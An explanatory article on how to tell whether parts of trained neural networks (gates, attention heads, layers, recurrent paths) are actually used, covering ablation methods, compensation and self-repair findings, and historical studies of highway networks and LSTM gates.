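# When trained networks leave most of their architectural machinery unused

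## What does it mean for part of a trained network to be unused?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Designers choose its architecture, meaning the number of layers, the operations in each layer, and where each result goes. The architecture determines which functions the network could compute, a range theorists call its expressivity, and training selects one of them by setting the weights. That function may use little of what the architecture allows. Trained networks often contain gates whose values hardly change, attention heads that output almost nothing, late layers that make only small corrections, and recurrent paths that do not affect the answer.

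Whether part of a trained network counts as unused depends on the definition of "unused". Removing a gate can break a network even if a fixed number could replace the gate's output. A layer can appear to contribute nothing on ten thousand sentences and still be essential for the next one. A component is any part that an investigator can separate from the rest of the network, from a single neuron to a whole layer. Ablation means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with a fixed value, and measuring what changes.

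### The parts of a network

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training compares this output with the token that really came next. The usual loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token: 0 for a probability of 1, and about 4.6 for a probability of 1 in 100. Gradient descent works out, for each weight w, how fast the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss:

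w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Training updates the weights repeatedly over enormous amounts of text. A weight with no influence on the loss has a gradient of zero, so it gets no update from the data. The loss also measures only the network's predictions, and has no term that rewards using the components its designers included.

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share a design but have different weights. For each token the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains the name "residual stream" for this running sum by the fact that a layer adds to its input and does not replace it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update that layer l makes to the stream h in two steps:

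ĥₗ = hₗ + Attention(Norm(hₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = ĥₗ + MLP(Norm(ĥₗ))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and multiplies a learned vector by the result. After the last layer, the stream holds the token's initial vector plus everything the layers have added, and a final step converts this sum into probabilities. Because each layer adds to the stream, a layer that outputs zero leaves it unchanged for the next layer. If each layer replaced its input instead, an output of zero would erase everything before it.

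An MLP handles each token separately, so information moves between tokens through attention heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a head as a unit that reads from the residual stream at the current and earlier positions and writes to it at the current position. The head gives each position j a weight αⱼ and writes the sum of αⱼxⱼW, where xⱼ is the vector at position j and W is a learned matrix. The weights come from a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to 1, so a head cannot give every position zero weight. To write almost nothing on some input, it must put its weight on positions whose vectors W shrinks to almost zero, or the contributions must cancel.

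A gate multiplies one signal by a number that the network computes from another. In the notation of Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, the gated signal is

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where Y is the signal, X is the input that controls the gate, W holds the gate's weights, and ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry. The function σ is usually the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At 0 the gate blocks the signal, at 1 it passes the signal whole, and because X differs from token to token the gate can in principle open for some inputs and close for others.

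Gates first became common in recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size state from each step to the next. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) writes this rule as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where hₜ is the new state, hₜ₋₁ is the old state and xₜ is the new token. In the best-known design, the long short-term memory (LSTM), a "forget gate" controls how quickly the old memory fades by multiplying it at every step. Newer architectures such as linear attention also store the past in a fixed-size state. Recurrence can also run through a network's depth. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times before producing an output, and each pass starts from the previous pass's result.

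### Five meanings of "unused"

A very small network makes the exact definitions easy to see. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studies networks with one layer of hidden units, each of which bends its input with the S-shaped function tanh:

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

Unit i has an incoming weight bᵢ, a bias cᵢ (a fixed number added to its input) and an outgoing weight aᵢ.

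If aᵢ is zero, the unit's output never reaches the network's output, so deleting the unit leaves f the same for every x. This is the strictest meaning of "unused". No amount of testing on sample inputs can establish it, but in a network this small, inspecting the weights can.

If bᵢ is zero instead, the unit is active but constant. For example, a unit with aᵢ = 2, bᵢ = 0 and cᵢ = 1 adds 2 · tanh(1), about 1.52, to every output. Deleting it lowers every output by that amount, so someone who judged by deletion alone would call it important. But if one also adds 2 · tanh(1) to d, the function stays exactly the same, so the unit isn't needed to supply the constant.

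Two units are duplicates when they have the same incoming weight and the same bias. Their activations are always equal, so a single unit with outgoing weight aᵢ + aⱼ can replace both. Whether removing just one of them noticeably changes the output depends on the later layers. Suppose two neurons each contribute 5 to the input of a later sigmoid. The sigmoid outputs 0.99995 with both present, 0.993 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Removing either neuron alone barely changes the output, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this to an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it.

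For the small tanh network this list is nearly complete. Sussmann proved in 1992 that such a network can lose a unit without changing its function if and only if some unit has a zero outgoing weight, some unit has a zero incoming weight, or two units are duplicates, including mirror-image duplicates whose incoming weights and biases have opposite signs. These exact cases are vanishingly rare among all possible weight settings, but training does not pick settings at random, and the practical question is whether a network lies close to a smaller one. Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether a network lies within a given distance of one that needs only a given number of units is NP-complete, which means that no known method answers it efficiently in every case. Since counting the units a network needs is this hard with one hidden layer, we should not expect a clean count for a transformer.

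Larger networks have more than one route from input to output, so a component can be bypassed. Suppose a model with both attention heads and a recurrent state must repeat a name from fifty tokens back. It could fetch the name through attention or carry it in the state. If the answer depends only on what attention fetches, the recurrent path is bypassed for this task, even when the state contains the name. The bypassed path is like Billy's rock in Mueller's version of the story, which flies through empty air because Suzy's arrives first. Unlike a duplicate, it contributes nothing while the other route works. If the other route is cut, the bypassed path may take over. Researchers call this compensation, and it makes the component that was doing the work look dispensable too. The bypassed path may also be unable to take over without further training, because it was never trained to do the task.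 These two cases look the same until someone cuts the route in use.

A network needs some components only on rare inputs. A neuron that matters only for one unusual programming language will look dead on a test set of newspaper prose. If a component matters on one token in 100,000, a test on 10,000 typical tokens has about a 90 percent chance of including none of the relevant ones. Averaging also hides the component's effect. If removing it raises the loss by 5 on each relevant token, the average loss rises by only 0.00005. When Csordás and colleagues skip layers to see what depends on them, they record the largest effect across several prompts because some late layers "might only be used rarely". A dormant head, one that contributes almost nothing on a given kind of input, may also matter only on rare inputs, so the description should always include the kind of input.

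### A gate that stays open

The constant case deserves a worked example because so many architectures depend on gates. Take a gate with the value

g = σ(w·x + 4)

where x is the input, w holds the learned weights, and 4 is a learned bias. Suppose that over all the text of interest w·x stays between −0.2 and 0.2. At the lower end the gate is σ(3.8), about 0.978, and at the upper end σ(4.2), about 0.985. In the middle it is 0.982. The input does influence the gate, but the whole of that influence covers a range of 0.007.

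This is partly because w·x itself moves so little, and partly because the sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero. Its slope is 0.25 at zero, where it is steepest, but only about 0.018 at 4. With no bias, the same movement in w·x would carry the gate from 0.45 to 0.55, a range fourteen times as wide. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ohno, Kanai and Ida, 2022) discusses this flattening, usually called saturation, and points out that it also makes gradients small, so training can hardly change the gate's weights.

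We can ablate the gate in two ways. Setting g to zero shuts the channel and removes a signal that everything downstream had been receiving at 98 percent strength, which may ruin the network if the channel carries anything important. Fixing g at 0.982 changes the signal by at most 0.4 percent on any input, so the network will behave almost as before. The network therefore uses the channel but not the gating. An investigator who only set g to zero would report that the gate is essential, and one who only fixed it at 0.982 might report that it is useless, because the first means the channel by "gate" and the second means the input's control over it.

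This conclusion can change depending on where the gate sits. Suppose it is the forget gate of a recurrent network, which multiplies the memory at every token. After 100 tokens, a gate held at 0.978 has kept 11 percent of the memory, and one held at 0.985 has kept 23 percent. If w·x moves up and down within its range, these differences mostly cancel and 0.982 remains a good replacement. But if one kind of text keeps w·x at the top of its range for long stretches and another keeps it at the bottom, the fixed value causes noticeable errors in the memory. Whether a gate counts as constant therefore depends on how much its variation affects the output, and the width of its range is only a first indication.

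Some designers initialize gates this way. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a looped transformer in which the gate's input weights start near zero and its bias starts at −2. The gate then has roughly the same value, 0.12, at every pass and position, so each pass keeps 88 percent of the previous state. This is meant to let gradients travel back through many passes. Over 16 passes, the path through the retained state preserves about 13 percent of the gradient, compared with 0.0015 percent when the bias is zero. The gate's value therefore matters a great deal before the gate responds to any input, and training determines whether it ever does.

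### Unused at the end, useful on the way

All five meanings describe a finished network and leave open whether the component did anything during training. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, warns in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that a structure may be "vestigial", meaning that it developed early and is not important to how the final model works. It may even hold the model back. Saphra's earlier essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, criticises the habit of explaining a network from its final state alone.

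Surplus components may also help training without becoming part of the solution. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) proposes that a large network contains, at initialization, a much smaller one that could be trained alone from the same initial weights to comparable accuracy. On this view, the large network provides many candidates, and training finds one that happened to start with favorable weights. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) similarly describes the full network as a search space. The 2018 paper explicitly conjectures that gradient descent finds such a subnetwork but does not test this experimentally. Even if the conjecture is wrong, being able to delete half of a trained network without hurting its performance does not show that a network half the size would have learned the same thing.

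### Reading ability off the blueprint

Unused parts of a network matter in practice because people infer what a model can do from its architecture. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) calls parameter count, the number of weights, one of the primary factors shaping a model's capabilities. People draw similar inferences from depth. A standard transformer can take only as many sequential steps as its layers allow, so more layers should permit more complex reasoning. Safety researchers have built on this idea to define opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent computation a model can run without passing through a readable step such as written reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) computes upper bounds on it from the architecture, and Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque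 Serial Depth* (2026) defines a version that can be determined before training begins. Recurrence increases the concern about hidden reasoning, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) warns more generally that architectures that reason in internal vectors may allow more of it than present ones.

An upper bound on what an architecture can compute holds even if many of its components are unused, and it may be the right thing to compute for someone who wants to rule out a danger. Treating the bound as a description of the trained network, however, overstates what the network does. A looped model whose later passes return their input unchanged has the effective depth of its early passes. Duplicate neurons increase the parameter count but add little else. A recurrent network with constant forget gates forgets on a fixed schedule, whatever the text contains. Rarely needed components cause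 the opposite error, because an average over ordinary text understates what the model can do when an unusual problem requires them.

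## How can one tell whether a part is used?

An investigator can record what a component does while the network runs normally, interfere with it, or train another network without it. No single method detects every kind of unused part, and two careful investigators can reach opposite conclusions about the same component because they replaced its output with different values.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use a notation that covers most of the methods. Write A(x) for the value that component A normally has on input x, and M(x | A = a) for the model's output on x when A has the value a instead. The ablation gap is

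Δ = average loss with A replaced − average loss with A intact

Li and Janson measure the loss against the intact model's own predictions, while many other studies measure it against the correct answers. Ablation methods differ mainly in how they choose the value that replaces a part's output.

### Recording activity

For a gate g, the usual statistic is its variance, the average of (g(x) − ḡ)² over many inputs, where ḡ is the gate's mean. For a head or a layer, it is ‖c‖ / ‖h‖, the length of the vector c that the component adds to the residual stream h, divided by the length of h. Both can be computed for every component in one pass over a sample of text. A gate with a variance near zero is nearly constant on that text, and a component with a ratio near zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

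Neither number measures what later layers do with the signal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a strong signal can have no effect. If a later weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0 for some vector v, then adding v to the stream doesn't change the output of W, however large v is. A component that writes only such vectors can therefore write a strong signal without affecting that output. A weak signal can also have a large effect, as when slight variations in a forget gate accumulate over hundreds of tokens.

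A layer's output can also be large but partly cancelled by the next layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, averaged the cosine similarity between different layers' contributions over about 100,000 tokens. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, neighboring layers averaged about −0.2. If two such layers write vectors of equal length, the later one cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote, but adding up the lengths of their outputs counts both the writing and the cancelling as work. The cancelling layer isn't idle, though, since its correction changed when the researchers changed the strength of the previous layer's contribution.

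### Replacing the output with a constant

Zero ablation sets a component's output a to 0. If the component has no route to the network's output, Δ is exactly zero. If the component supplies the same constant for every input, zero ablation makes it look essential. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains this by splitting a head's output into a mean and a deviation, A(x) = μ + δ(x). Zeroing the output removes both terms, while freezing it at the mean, a = μ, removes only the deviation.

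If the damage grows with the squared error in the component's value, one can compute the difference:

average of (A(x) − a)² = variance of A + (μ − a)²

Suppose the open gate in the earlier example takes values spread evenly between 0.978 and 0.985. Freezing the gate at its mean gives a squared error of about 0.000004, while zeroing it gives about 0.96. A part is therefore acting as a constant if zeroing it causes a large error but freezing it causes almost none. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) already used a "mean replacement penalty" to find dead units, and the same test suits the input-dependent signals of state-space models, a family of recurrent networks.

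The mean can be a poor replacement value. A gate that is closed on half the tokens and fully open on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found neurons with two typical values, neither of them zero, and propose substituting the most common value. Li and Janson instead search for the constant a* that gives the lowest expected loss, using gradient descent starting from the mean. They prove that no replacement that ignores the input can do better on average, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants and can't be lower than the smallest of them.

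The gap under "optimal ablation" is the most direct measure of whether a fixed number could replace the component. However, it is measured with the rest of the network in place, so a bypassed path also has a gap of zero, because another route supplies the answer.

Coding errors can invalidate these tests. An attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads in a final projection, so setting some of the layer's output channels to zero after that step removes part of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with the correct procedure in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The two procedures' measurements of the heads' effects on a copying task correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

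### Values from other inputs

Resample ablation replaces a component's value A(x) with A(x′), its value on an unrelated input x′, and averages the results over many choices of x′. This changes nothing if the component is constant, because A(x′) equals A(x). If the component varies, the replacement provides wrong information, whereas zeroing or freezing it would provide none.

In a transplant, the investigator chooses a pair of inputs and checks whether the answer follows the transplanted value. Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification. A typical prompt introduces Mary and John, names John again as the giver of a drink, and stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". The usual measure is the margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is a token's raw score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The altered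 input has the same wording but three different names, so no name repeats.

Write Y(x, A(x′)) for the margin when the model reads x but head A has its value from x′. Two measurements are possible:

gain from inserting the head = Y(altered, A(normal)) − Y(altered)

loss from replacing the head = Y(normal) − Y(normal, A(altered))

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the effects of transplanting and removing each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. Transplanting the output of one head in layer 9 raised the margin by 2.575, the largest increase from any head. Replacing that head's output in a normal run lowered the margin by only 0.294. The two results differ because the head's effect depends on what the rest of the network contributes. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*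 (2026) proves for an idealized model that redundancy can produce this pattern. If several components each carry enough information to decide the answer, transplanting any one of them flips it, but removing any one changes nothing. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports a sizable gap between transplant and removal in all five cases examined in a pretrained model. The same disagreement can arise over the recurrent path of a hybrid model, which combines recurrence with attention.

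A successful transplant shows that a component can influence the answer, which is weaker than showing that the network depends on it. It may not show even that, because a transplant that copies only part of an activation can create a state the network never produces by itself. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural states that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the center and so outside the disc. Such a state may be harmless, or it may activate a pathway that no normal input activates and still yield the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that distance from the natural states can't distinguish the harmless states from the others, since both kinds lie outside the natural range.

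### Removing several parts at once

Removing one part at a time gives misleading results whenever another part can take over. Suppose that heads A and B can both retrieve the name "Mary". Head A adds 4 to the margin. Head B, in a later layer, adds 4 only if the name is not yet in the residual stream. In the intact network, A contributes 4 and B contributes 0, so the margin is 4. If only A is removed, B contributes 4 and the margin is still 4. If only B is removed, the margin also stays at 4. If both are removed, the margin is 0 and the model can only guess between the names.

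The interaction between the two heads puts a number on this:

I(A, B) = Δ(both removed) − Δ(A removed) − Δ(B removed)

If Δ is the fall in the margin, I is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4, because removing both heads lowers the margin by 4 and removing either one alone doesn't lower it. I would be zero if the effect of removing both equaled the sum of the separate effects, and negative if each head mattered less without the other, as happens when one passes information to the other. The removals would give the same results if both heads always wrote 4 and a later step capped the total at 4. Activity statistics would distinguish the two cases, because both heads would be active with the cap, but only one is active in the backup arrangement.

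The main obstacle is the number of combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid searching through these combinations by first removing a set of heads they already know to matter, then measuring how much the effect of removing each remaining head grows. In the example, removing B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 4 once A is gone, so B's score is 4.

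Gong and colleagues applied the method to three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, for which earlier researchers had identified eight backups. Removing the three heads changed the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. When they ranked all the remaining heads by single ablation, a true backup came above a randomly chosen other head 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Ranking by the growth score raised this to 94 percent. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activity, gradient and single-removal effect, so no score based only on these measurements can always tell them apart.

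Removing more parts isn't always a stricter test. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with their values from altered prompts, the margin fell by 3.68, but it fell by 4.75 when they replaced only the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task. The other 118 heads help while the circuit works and push toward the wrong name when it doesn't. Three heads that earlier work had labeled as backups had about the same effect whether or not the primary heads were working, which suggests that they contribute independently.

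### Training again without the part

The methods above leave all the other weights unchanged. In retraining, the investigator instead trains a second network from scratch without the component, using the same data, computing budget and number of weights, and compares the two networks' losses. Each design needs several random starts, because losses also differ between runs of the same design.

If a network retrained without the component reaches the same loss as the original, training can find an equally good solution without it, but the original network may still rely on it heavily. A component can also help gradient descent during training and then go unused in the finished network. Retraining is therefore useful for deciding whether to include a component in a design, while ablation tests whether one particular network uses it. Retraining a large model also takes about as much compute as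 the original training.

The remaining methods give the following results for a part with no route to the output, a constant part, a duplicate and a bypassed path. All of them miss parts that matter only on rare inputs, unless the test includes those inputs.

| Method | No route to output | Constant | Duplicate | Bypassed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity statistics | May look busy | No variation | Two equal signals | May look busy |
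| Zeroing | No effect | Often a large effect | Often little effect | No effect |
| Freezing at the best constant | No effect | No effect | Often little effect | No effect |
| Value from another input | No effect | No effect | Depends on how later layers combine the copies | No effect |
| Removal together with the copy or the route in use | No added effect | Same as zeroing | Large effect | Large added effect if the path can take over |

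### Compensation in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. In each run they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They distinguished the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logit of the model's top answer, from its total effect, which is how far that logit moves once all later layers have responded to the replacement.

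For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement may also disturb later layers. In the examples the paper shows, a later attention layer contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The compensation tracked the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92 percent of the variance. This happened even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which some researchers had suspected as the cause because it randomly disables units during training and so rewards redundancy.

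Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and its removal lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed it, in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven, and on some tokens it exceeded the loss.

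Part of this repair needs no other head or neuron. Before the final step, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to some S′ and the remaining logits grow:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Then Δlogit is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though the outputs of all other components are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

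They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that it has one. On this account, later components already oppose an earlier component's signal in the intact network, so deleting the signal also removes the opposition. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one reacts by subtracting 0.7x, deleting the early one lowers the total by only 0.3x, even though no other component has taken over its role.

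To test this, they varied the strength λ of an internal signal that separates true from false statements, with 1 for the normal signal, 0 for none and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement. Their account predicts that a later component's contribution E follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

with a negative slope γ for a component that opposes the signal. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears would give a flat stretch followed by a rise. Across four models, 68 of 81 candidate components had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal. In the true-or-false task,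 however, the candidates were all components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and results from two tasks leave room for dormant backups elsewhere. The difference matters here because an opposing component is at work in the intact network, whereas a dormant backup contributes nothing until something fails.

The newest study, from November 2026, finds that compensation weakens as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed name-retrieving heads from six Pythia models, which share their training data and range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They account for the damage with an identity:

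H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution the removed heads made to the margin, and H is the harm that reaches the output. R is the reduction in suppression by heads that normally suppress the predicted name, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization. At D = 0.5, the loss was fully offset in the smallest model, whose margin ended 0.05 above normal. In the largest model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained as harm.

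Larger models compensate less for removed heads, partly because their suppressing heads subtract less. These heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so there is less suppression to release. The 12-billion-parameter model still compensates somewhat. After a removal with D = 0.85, harm was 0.58, and it rose to 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues prevented selected heads from responding. On this task, removing one group of heads therefore shows how much the model uses them more accurately in a large model than in a small one. This may not hold for other tasks, since the study tested only short prompts built from templates.

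### How the replacement value changes the verdict

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, when it resembles the value for some other input or conflicts with what the rest of the network computes. Zeroing, freezing at the mean, resampling and optimal ablation all delete the same information, so any excess over the gap under optimal ablation comes from spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the gap under zeroing, 17.7 percent of that under resampling and 33.0 percent of that under freezing at the mean, so most of the damage these three methods measured there came from the replacement value.

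An example in the notation of Ahmad and colleagues shows how zeroing can insert a signal. The strength that results from setting a component to v is

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where a is its value on this statement, a′ its value on the opposite statement, and m their midpoint. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. On the true statement, zeroing gives λ = 2 · (2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2. That is twice the signal of a false statement, and only the value 2 would have removed the signal. On the false statement, zeroing gives λ = 2 and doubles the signal it was supposed to delete.

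The choice between setting a component to zero and freezing it at its mean matters less when the mean is already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units involved in grammar. Their effects correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models with near-zero means, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differ from zero. Pochinkov and colleagues disabled a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B by replacing their values. Next-token accuracy fell from 60 percent to 51 percent with each neuron's most common value, 50 percent with its mean, 48 percent with zero, and between 18 and 27 percent with values from random text.

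Rushing and Nanda raise the more general objection that an ablation can put the network into a state that no input would produce and that it was never trained to handle. Zeroing is the worst method in this respect because it changes the length of the residual stream most. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, zeroing the head always reduced the normalization factor, while resampling did so 91 percent of the time. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to that logit. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

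The objection applies more to findings that a part is used than to findings that it is unused. If a network breaks after an unnatural replacement, the replacement itself may have caused the failure. If the network performs as before, it probably did not depend on the part while its other routes were intact, although rescaling can hide a modest loss.

### Which inputs, and which score

An ablation result applies to the inputs tested. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Zeroing them lowered scores by 40.6 points on GSM8K and 60.2 on arithmetic, but by 1.0 on general tasks. Freezing them at their means gave nearly the same figures, so the replacement value can't explain the difference between tasks. Someone who tested only the general tasks would have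 called these heads idle. Similarly, a head that is dormant on prose may be active on code.

A large sample limits this risk but doesn't remove it. If a component has no effect on any of n independent tokens, then with 95 percent confidence it matters on fewer than about 3/n of such tokens. After a million tokens with no effect, the component could still matter on up to about three in a million, and on any number of tokens in a kind of text that the sample leaves out. Neighboring tokens in a document aren't independent, so the real limit is looser.

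Ordinary benchmark scores are even weaker evidence about single parts, because they measure only whether answers are right, and any route through the network can produce a right answer. A model with an idle recurrent path scores as well as one with a working path if attention finds the same answers. Accuracy also ignores margins, so a correct name that leads by 2.57 counts the same as one that leads by 0.1. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at 4-bit precision, with deliberately crude rounding, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output margin fell by only 0.54.

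### A short protocol

1. Before measuring anything, specify the component, the behavior and the kinds of input. Set part of the inputs aside for the final test.
2. Check the code. Replacing a component with its own normal value must change nothing, and removing one head must leave the other heads in its layer untouched.
3. Record the variance and relative size of the component's output, separately for each kind of input.
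4. Zero the component, freeze it at its mean and resample it. If the verdicts differ, search for the best constant. Repeat with the final normalization factor held fixed.
5. Compare the effect with that of random components of the same type and in the same layers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* used 1,000 random draws for each comparison, and the five heads it had selected on one half of the data clearly exceeded them on the other half.
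6. Report the largest effects on single inputs along with the average.
7. If removal costs little, keep the component out and look for others whose removal now costs more than before. Then remove these together with it.
8. Transplant the component's whole output between natural inputs, in both directions.
9. Word the verdict narrowly, for example "constant on English news text" or "bypassed on name retrieval". Retrain without the component only if the question is whether a future network should include it.

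## Do trained gates respond to their inputs?

Designers give a network gates so that it can process different inputs differently. After training, a gate may not respond to its input, because a gate that holds the same value for every input can also lower the loss. Researchers have asked whether trained gates respond to their inputs for about as long as very deep networks have existed.

### Highway networks

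Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, introduced highway networks, in which a gate lets each unit pass its input along unchanged. For a layer with input x, the output is

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

H(x) is the layer's ordinary computation, and T(x) is a sigmoid gate with its own weights and bias. At T = 0 the unit copies its input, and at T = 1 it outputs only H(x). The gates' biases started out negative, so almost every unit initially copied its input, and gradients could pass back through many layers. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a 100-layer highway network reached a loss more than a hundred times lower than an ordinary network of similar size did.

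To find out whether the gates had learned to do more than stay at one value, Srivastava and colleagues examined two trained 50-layer networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 categories. The biases had started at −2 and −4, which put the gates near 0.12 and 0.02. Most of the biases then fell further during training, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

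In the CIFAR-100 network, the early layers had the most negative biases but also the most active gates on average, so the lower biases had not simply closed the gates. Any single image opened only a few gates, but most gates were active when averaged over all images, so different images must have opened different ones. A very negative bias makes a gate selective because only a strong input signal can open it. With a bias of −4, a signal of 0 leaves the gate at 0.02, while a signal of 5 opens it to 0.73. In the MNIST network, the average pattern for images of a 0 or a 7 also differed from the overall average, mainly in the first 15 layers.

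Activity statistics can't establish that this movement mattered, so Srivastava and colleagues also closed all the gates of one layer at a time, making the layer copy its input, and measured the error on the whole training set. This ablation is gentler than most because the network started with its gates closed or nearly closed. On MNIST, the error rose significantly when they closed any one of the early layers, but layers 15 to 45 appeared to matter much less. The signal in that network also changed mostly in the first 15 or so layers, compared with about 40 in the CIFAR-100 network. If a layer can stay closed for every image without raising the error, its gates don't need to respond to the input, at least while the other layers are in place. This seems to have been true of more gates on MNIST, the easier task.

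### Fixing the gates of an LSTM

An LSTM has three gates. It updates its memory c and produces an output y at each step t by

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · zₜ

yₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

where z is the new content, f the forget gate, i the input gate and o the output gate. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, trained networks from scratch with one of these gates fixed at 1, along with several other variants, on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. They tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each variant, which took 5,400 training runs and about 15 years of processor time. Performance fell on all three tasks without the forget gate. Without the input gate or the output gate it fell on speech and handwriting, but not significantly on the chorales.

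Later designs used fewer gates by merging them. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) describes a simplified version of the gated recurrent unit, which is already simpler than the LSTM. This version couples the unit's two gates into one and performs about as well as the original with two-thirds of the parameters. The paper also notes that Greff and colleagues never tried an LSTM with only a forget gate.

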